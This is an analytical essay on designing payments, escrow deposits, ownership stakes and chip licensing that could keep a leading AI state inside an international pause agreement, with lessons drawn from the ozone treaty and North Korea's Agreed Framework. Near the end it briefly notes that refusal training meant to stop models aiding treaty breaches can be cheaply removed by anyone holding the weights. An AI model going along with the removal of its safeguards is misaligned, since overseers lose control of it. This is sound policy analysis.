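In November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. New contributions will average about $120 million a year, down from the $175.2 million a year that the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set for the previous three years. Technical advisers had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The package covers at most 57% of that estimate, though the Secretariat calls it adequate. A state that gave up a strategic technology for payments would have reason to notice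 how quickly donors cut back.

The Protocol's other incentive is a ban on trading the controlled chemicals, and many products containing them, with countries that stay outside. Outsiders stood to lose more trade as more countries joined. Barrett attributes near-universal membership mostly to these restrictions. The threat was credible because cutting off trade also protected members' own industries from competitors who ignored the rules. He says the payments made the agreement worthwhile for developing countries, which might otherwise have had to choose between losing trade and paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. No one can separate the two effects precisely, since the restrictions and the payments applied to developing countries at the same time.

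The United States, one of the largest CFC producers, needed no payment to stop making them. A US government study in the late 1980s estimated that the country's benefits from stopping, mostly avoided skin cancers, would be dozens of times its costs even if it acted alone. Chemical companies such as DuPont could also expect to sell the substitutes.

Countries report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended by 2010. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. The Secretariat says measured HFC-23 still exceeds what countries report, and in November 2026 the members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. The Protocol has survived despite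 the cheating and the gaps in monitoring, and its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

### Reactors and fuel oil for North Korea

In the early 1990s, North Korea was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a working reactor that could produce plutonium for bombs, with two much larger ones under construction. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it promised to freeze these reactors and its plant for extracting plutonium. The United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and to arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The two governments also agreed to ease trade restrictions and move towards normal diplomatic relations.

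The deal made each side's largest steps depend on earlier steps by the other. North Korea would receive the new reactors' key nuclear parts only after satisfying international inspectors about its past plutonium production. It would finish dismantling its old plants only when the second new reactor was complete. Until then, it kept the plants and about 8,000 used fuel rods that contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

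An international consortium delivered roughly 3.5 million tonnes of oil, though shipments often ran late. The United States contributed about $400 million to the consortium, while South Korea and Japan paid for most of the reactor work. Builders did not pour concrete for the first reactor's foundations until August 2002, and the project was only about a third finished when work stopped the following year. Washington did not substantially ease its trade sanctions on North Korea until 2000, and the two countries never established normal relations.

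North Korea kept the freeze at its known plutonium sites for eight years, while international inspectors monitored them. Elsewhere, it was acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea and said that it had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

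One explanation is that North Korea cheated. The framework committed it to an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment, but the North began dealing with a Pakistani supplier while the oil was still arriving. On this view, the payments supported a government that had found another way to build a bomb.

Other accounts give more weight to American delays. Republicans who opposed the deal took control of Congress weeks after it was signed, and there were repeated fights over money for the oil. North Korea may have pursued enrichment in case the United States failed to deliver. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited North Korea's nuclear sites several times, argues that Washington made a serious mistake by abandoning the plutonium freeze over an enrichment programme that was still years from producing a bomb. John Bolton, then a senior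 State Department official, later wrote that he had wanted a reason to end the framework and that the enrichment finding gave him one.

The accounts are compatible. North Korea cheated and the United States delivered late, so each gave the other grounds for doubt. Stopping the oil in response to a programme that inspectors could not see still did harm, because it ended a freeze they could verify. But the framework achieved more than its collapse suggests. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

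### How much could a cheat win?

Under the seal and ozone treaties, some states paid others repeatedly, and the payers gained more from the resulting restraint than they spent. Both treaties also used trade restrictions to put states outside them at a disadvantage. North Korea received repeated payments too, but it was already so isolated that losing more trade was a weaker threat, and it had much more to gain by breaking its commitments.

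| Treaty | What a cheat could gain | How long others had to respond | Could they reverse the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | Skins from a few hunting seasons | Months, and the herd could survive a bad season | Yes, unless hunters wiped out the herd |
| Washington Naval Treaty | A larger fleet for some years | About three years for a new battleship | Mostly, by building ships of their own |
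| Montreal Protocol | Cheaper refrigerants and foams | Years | Slowly, as the gases break down over decades |
| Agreed Framework | A nuclear arsenal | Months once the inspectors had gone | Nobody has managed it |

A leading AI state's position is closest to North Korea's in the last two columns of the table. In Gan's model, the laggard has at most 12 months to respond to a leader's breakout, after which the leader keeps full strategic control. A state that had fallen that far behind could not recover by restarting its own programme, whereas a navy could catch up by building more ships.

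Whether payment is needed depends heavily on how much a country could gain by cheating. In Gan's baseline with equal shares, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breakout that wins full strategic control is worth 3.2. If a breakout won only part of that control, its value under the same formula would fall in proportion. A country that expected to win less than about 78% of control would therefore have no reason to cheat, even without inspections or payments. (The 78% is a new calculation from the paper's figures.) Battleships could probably never have won any of the Washington powers that much control, but a government that expects the winner to take everything thinks AI would.

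## How could payments be designed to survive the trigger?

Governments would agree on the payments before anyone knew which state would lead or by how much, but the leader would know both when it decided whether to stay. The other states would have to keep paying a government that might be preparing to leave.

### A sum fixed too early

Gan's payoffs can show how a payment that looked sufficient at signing falls short later. Suppose the agreement divides control of AI equally, which makes complying worth 2.5 to the leader, and states outside the race provide the payment. A breakout is worth 3.2 if it wins full control and proportionately less if it wins only part. At signing, negotiators think the eventual leader is equally likely to have a small lead, enough to win 70% of control, or a large one, enough to win all of it. The example leaves out inspections, and the two leads are invented.

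| Lead at the trigger | Value of a breakout | Payment needed | Result of a fixed payment of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.24 | 0 | The leader stays, but would have stayed anyway |
| Large | 3.20 | 0.70 | The leader is 0.48 short and leaves |
| Average of the two | 2.72 | 0.35 | It covers the average gain of 0.22 |

A fixed payment of 0.70 would keep the leader in the agreement whether its lead was small or large. A payment indexed to the size of the lead would do the same at half the average cost, because the payers would owe nothing for a small lead.

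However, indexing would give states another reason to race before the trigger, because once a lead is large enough to win about 78% of control, each further percentage point raises the payment by 0.032. Justen also mentions this danger in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. A fixed sum rewards a state for being first but not for being further ahead. Capping the payment would limit the problem, and so would basing it on the average lead over the previous two years, which a last-minute sprint would change only a little.

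The parties would also need to measure the lead. They might set a fixed payment for each month of it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The leader would want to overstate its lead, and the payers would want to understate it. But to prove its claim, the leader would have to show inspectors its best unreleased models, which it might otherwise hide.

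The payment may have to rise during the pause as well, because the response window shrinks as both countries install more chips. Take Gan's baseline with equal shares, in the variant where the leader's secret programme also speeds up. Monitoring that just deters the leader at the start would catch a breakout in time only 20% of the time after a year and 12% after two. To keep the leader in with the same monitoring, other states would have to pay it 0.26 after one year and 0.45 after two. (These are new calculations, and they assume that payment stops as soon as the leader breaks out.)

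### Instalments or a lump sum

A lump sum paid at the trigger would remove the leader's risk of default, but paying in instalments lets the payers withhold money if the leader breaks out. However, the amount still to come shrinks with each instalment. Suppose other states owe the leader ten yearly instalments of 1, and a breakout would bring it 3.5 at any time. After six instalments the leader would lose 4 by breaking out, so it stays, but after the seventh it would lose only 3, so it leaves. The payers could make the last instalments larger, but then the leader would have to trust them for longer.

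Open-ended payments avoid having a last instalment. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives a condition for such arrangements to hold. The paper is about AI companies that share resources through a paid intermediary and lose future deals if they go around it. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

one-off gain from cheating < benefit per period × γ / (1 − γ),

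where γ is the weight a company gives to the next period relative to this one. At γ = 0.9, the threat of losing future benefits can deter a gain worth nine periods' benefits. At γ = 0.5, it can deter a gain worth only one.

Kapelko expects γ to be high among a few large companies, because they can count on dealing with one another again. But a government that thinks a breakout would transform its position within two years may care very little about an instalment due in year five.

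### Money and chips in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds assets and releases them only if the parties keep to their terms. If the payers deposit several years of payments in advance, the leader no longer has to fear that a parliament will refuse the next instalment. The leader can also protect the other states by depositing assets of its own, which it forfeits if it breaches the agreement. Justen suggests that the forfeited assets could go to the competitor.

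Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Much of their reasoning also applies to a promise to keep a pause. They argue that a state can't prove its good intentions by making sacrifices that don't depend on what it does later, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifices and wait for an opportunity. A deposit is more convincing because only a government that keeps its promise gets it back.

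It is hard to say when the leader should get its deposit back. If the date is fixed, the leader can wait until then and break out the next day. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that never has to be returned. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Another possibility is to return the deposit some years after AI reaches a stated level, which would at least give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

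The right size is uncertain too. A deposit that seems huge today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI, so Patell and Guest consider deposits that grow with the economy, or even historical artefacts, which AI couldn't make more plentiful. A larger deposit is also harder to justify to voters.

The leader might also use its new power to take the deposit back by force. The holder could respond by destroying the assets at the first sign of an attack, which would force the leader to strike its rival and the holder at the same time. In the example above, one year into the pause, a deposit of 0.26 would deter the leader if the holder could always confiscate it, even after a successful breakout. If the holder could confiscate it only when inspectors caught the leader in time, the deposit would have to be about 1.3, five times as large.

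Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today. Its main reason to accept would be fear of a preventive attack by a rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind. The payers could ask less of the leader by holding their own payments in escrow until it had complied for several years. The leader would then risk losing money it had earned by complying, though it would have little to lose in the first months.

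### Ownership stakes

If laggards owned 10% of the leader's AI companies, they would receive a share of the profits without the leader's legislature having to approve it each year. This would protect the leader's promise to share only if the leader's courts upheld the laggards' ownership, and the government could still move the most valuable work into a military laboratory in which nobody owns shares.

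Stakes can also weaken the response to a breakout. In Gan's baseline, a laggard that catches the leader breaking out gets 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by waiting. If the leader's success would add more than 0.4 to the value of the laggard's shares, the laggard does better by waiting. A leader that knows this would have less to fear from inspectors.

Giving the leader stakes in other countries' companies, such as their chipmakers, may be better. The leader would own something valuable instead of relying on a promise, and the companies' home states could confiscate the shares after a breach. Those states could also confiscate the shares without a breach, so the leader would probably want an outside tribunal to decide whether one had occurred.

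### Benefits that the leader can take back

If a leader can cut off a laggard's monitored access to a model for cheating, it can also cut off a laggard that has done nothing wrong. Justen points out that a recipient needs more trust in the provider when a benefit is easy to revoke. A country that rebuilt its hospitals around a foreign model would have reason to worry about losing access.

A power station, a cash transfer or a copy of the model's weights would remove that worry, but the laggard would keep them even if it cheated. Large permanent transfers could also amount to power-sharing, which the leader might refuse. A third country could run the model and cut off access only after a tribunal found a breach, but the leader would have to trust that country to keep the weights safe.

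### What bargaining over territory shows

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analyses a similar dilemma. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, which is both valuable in itself and a source of military strength. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each side's chance of winning a war depends on how much land it held in the previous round. Neither can commit not to demand more once it grows stronger.

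One might expect a state to fight before its position gets worse. It doesn't if the odds of winning change smoothly with territory, because the proposer can always ask for a slice too small to be worth a war. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, that slice is

c(1 − δ)²,

where c is the cost of war to the state giving way and δ is the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, it gives up 0.5% of all the land each round until it has none left. If land had no effect on military strength, it would give up c(1 − δ), or 5%, at once and nothing after that.

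The outcome depends on how strongly land affects power. If a little more land greatly improves a state's odds, the state that starts ahead usually ends up with nearly everything. If it makes only a small difference, the two sides tend to settle into a rough balance.

War can break out when a small concession would cause a jump in the recipient's power. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river. If either state loses its bank, the enemy can advance quickly to its capital. A somewhat stronger state may want more land. Both sides would prefer a small transfer to a war, but the weaker one refuses because it expects its rival to exploit the crossing.

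For an AI agreement, this favours payments that have little effect on power. If some effect is unavoidable, small transfers are safer than large ones. A few thousand chips a month would shift the balance gradually, and the leader could stop sending them. A copy of a model that can automate AI research is more like the riverbank, and a leader might refuse to hand it over even if both states would gain from an agreement that lasted. AI may also resemble the case in which one side takes nearly everything, because better models help build their successors.

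In Fearon's model, states know each other's strength, and the balance of power shifts only when one concedes land. A leading AI state can also grow stronger by installing more chips, so its rivals can't preserve the balance just by refusing to make concessions.

### Chips that stop working

Hardware could enforce some terms without a government having to act first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added security processor that could verify how the owner used the chip, enforce agreed limits and disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

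A licence that needs regular renewal could protect either side. The leader could supply licensed chips to a laggard and let the licences lapse if the laggard cheated. Other states could control the licences for the leader's chips. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A laggard could then stop a breakout without starting a dangerous race, which would make its response more credible.

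A state that can shut down its rival's chips after a breach can also do so during a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict another's chips. They suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They think the idea could still work even if it raised the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

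The factories would need close supervision. If someone had compromised 1,000 chips, inspectors who thoroughly tested a random sample of one chip in a thousand would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of them. Even this testing might not prevent theft, since a spy might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model.

Older chips are a bigger obstacle. When the trigger fired, the leader would already own many chips without the new processor, and other states would have to find and monitor them or persuade the leader to replace them. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, so work on it would have to start well before the milestone.

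### Steps that either side can undo

Justen suggests that China could halt its advanced AI programme without dismantling it, then restart if the United States broke its word. Small, reversible steps like this protect both sides, because neither loses much if the other defects. They would also have eased the 1946 quarrel over the order of steps, in which each government feared giving up something permanently before its rival did.

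The drawback is that a leader that kept its chips, staff and unfinished models could resume work quickly. Early cooperation wouldn't prove much either, because a government planning to leave at the best moment would also complete every minor step on time. The early steps would still give both sides practice at inspections and expose some misunderstandings while little was at stake.

Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new international organisation would work out the conditions for continuing development safely. States could then raise the cap on training computation in stages, and the payments could fall as the leader gave up less. But companies that knew the end date might spend the final months preparing to race.

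### When one side asks for more

The parties may reopen the bargain even if nobody cheats. In Fearon's model, small demands succeed because resisting any one of them is worse than giving way. The leading state could use the same tactic by threatening to leave unless each year's payment was slightly larger than the last.

The leader in the earlier example expects 80% of control in a race but accepts an equal split. Before monitoring costs, it needs a payment of 0.7 to stay, while the laggard would rather pay up to 1.9 than lose the agreement. The leader could therefore keep raising its demands long after it had received enough to make staying worthwhile. A laggard that paid so much would have a stronger reason to cheat, so the leader could destroy the agreement by asking for too much.

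The payers can apply pressure too. Once the leader's researchers have taken other jobs and its investors have moved their money elsewhere, leaving the agreement becomes less attractive, and the payers could cut the payments, as donors to the ozone fund did after countries had changed their factories.

A formula agreed at signing, with fixed review dates and a ceiling, would leave less room for such threats, but it might make the first negotiation harder. Fearon's later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states that care more about the future find an agreement easier to enforce but bargain harder over its terms. States would therefore have reason to hold out for better terms in a formula that would govern AI payments for decades.

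International law would give a leader little excuse to leave just because its lead had grown. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw over changed circumstances only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the original circumstances were essential to their consent, and the change radically alters what they still have to do. States would sign a triggered agreement because they foresaw that one of them might pull ahead, so the leader would struggle to meet the first condition.

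An ordinary withdrawal clause would be easier to use. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. If a leader could give notice and recover its deposit four months later, it would lose the money only if it broke out secretly. The holder should therefore keep the deposit well past the notice period. A government that feared being trapped might refuse those terms, so the length of the delay would have to be negotiated.

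### A leader that no longer needs the others

Justen warns that a state close to decisive superiority could break almost any commitment with few consequences. Advanced AI might give it new weapons, enormous wealth and protection from nuclear attack. The state would then have little use for payments and little reason to fear penalties. Other states might refuse every deal if they expected this to happen, even wrongly.

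Under Gan's formulas, the payment a leader needs could rise quickly as full control becomes more valuable. If surviving without any control is worth 1 and full control is worth 4, a leader that is certain to succeed needs a payment of 0.7 to accept an equal split. If full control were worth 40, it would need 13.3.

The leader may not be certain to succeed, however. If a failed breakout leads to a race, an unpaid leader would break out only if it thought its chance of success was above 68% when control is worth 4, or above 34% when control is worth 40. The threshold would never fall below 30%, however valuable control became. (These are also new calculations, with the model's other values unchanged.) Inspections, sabotage and technical problems would lower the leader's chance of success, so they could deter a leader that no affordable payment would satisfy.

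Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether AI could give any state decisive superiority. A nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate, and a state would have to meet several demanding technical conditions before it could tolerate that risk. Any superiority might also be temporary, in which case a commitment would have to last only until others caught up. These are good reasons to doubt that the danger is inevitable, but they help less if the leader's government believes the winner takes everything.

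Other states can also try to act before the leader becomes so powerful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers arrangements in which states threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects or build the means to switch them off. Both may depend on early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines, and on tracking where AI chips are. If these controls worked, payments would only have to keep the leader cooperating until the controls were in place.

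A more speculative possibility is to train AI systems to refuse to help break a treaty. Patell and Guest discuss this idea but point out that developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo such training. The model would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same restriction. Rivals would find all this very hard to verify.

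Setting the trigger earlier would be simpler. When the first payments fell due, the leader would still depend on foreign suppliers and have reason to fear retaliation. But its government would have less evidence that it needed to stop, and might argue that the danger was still years away.
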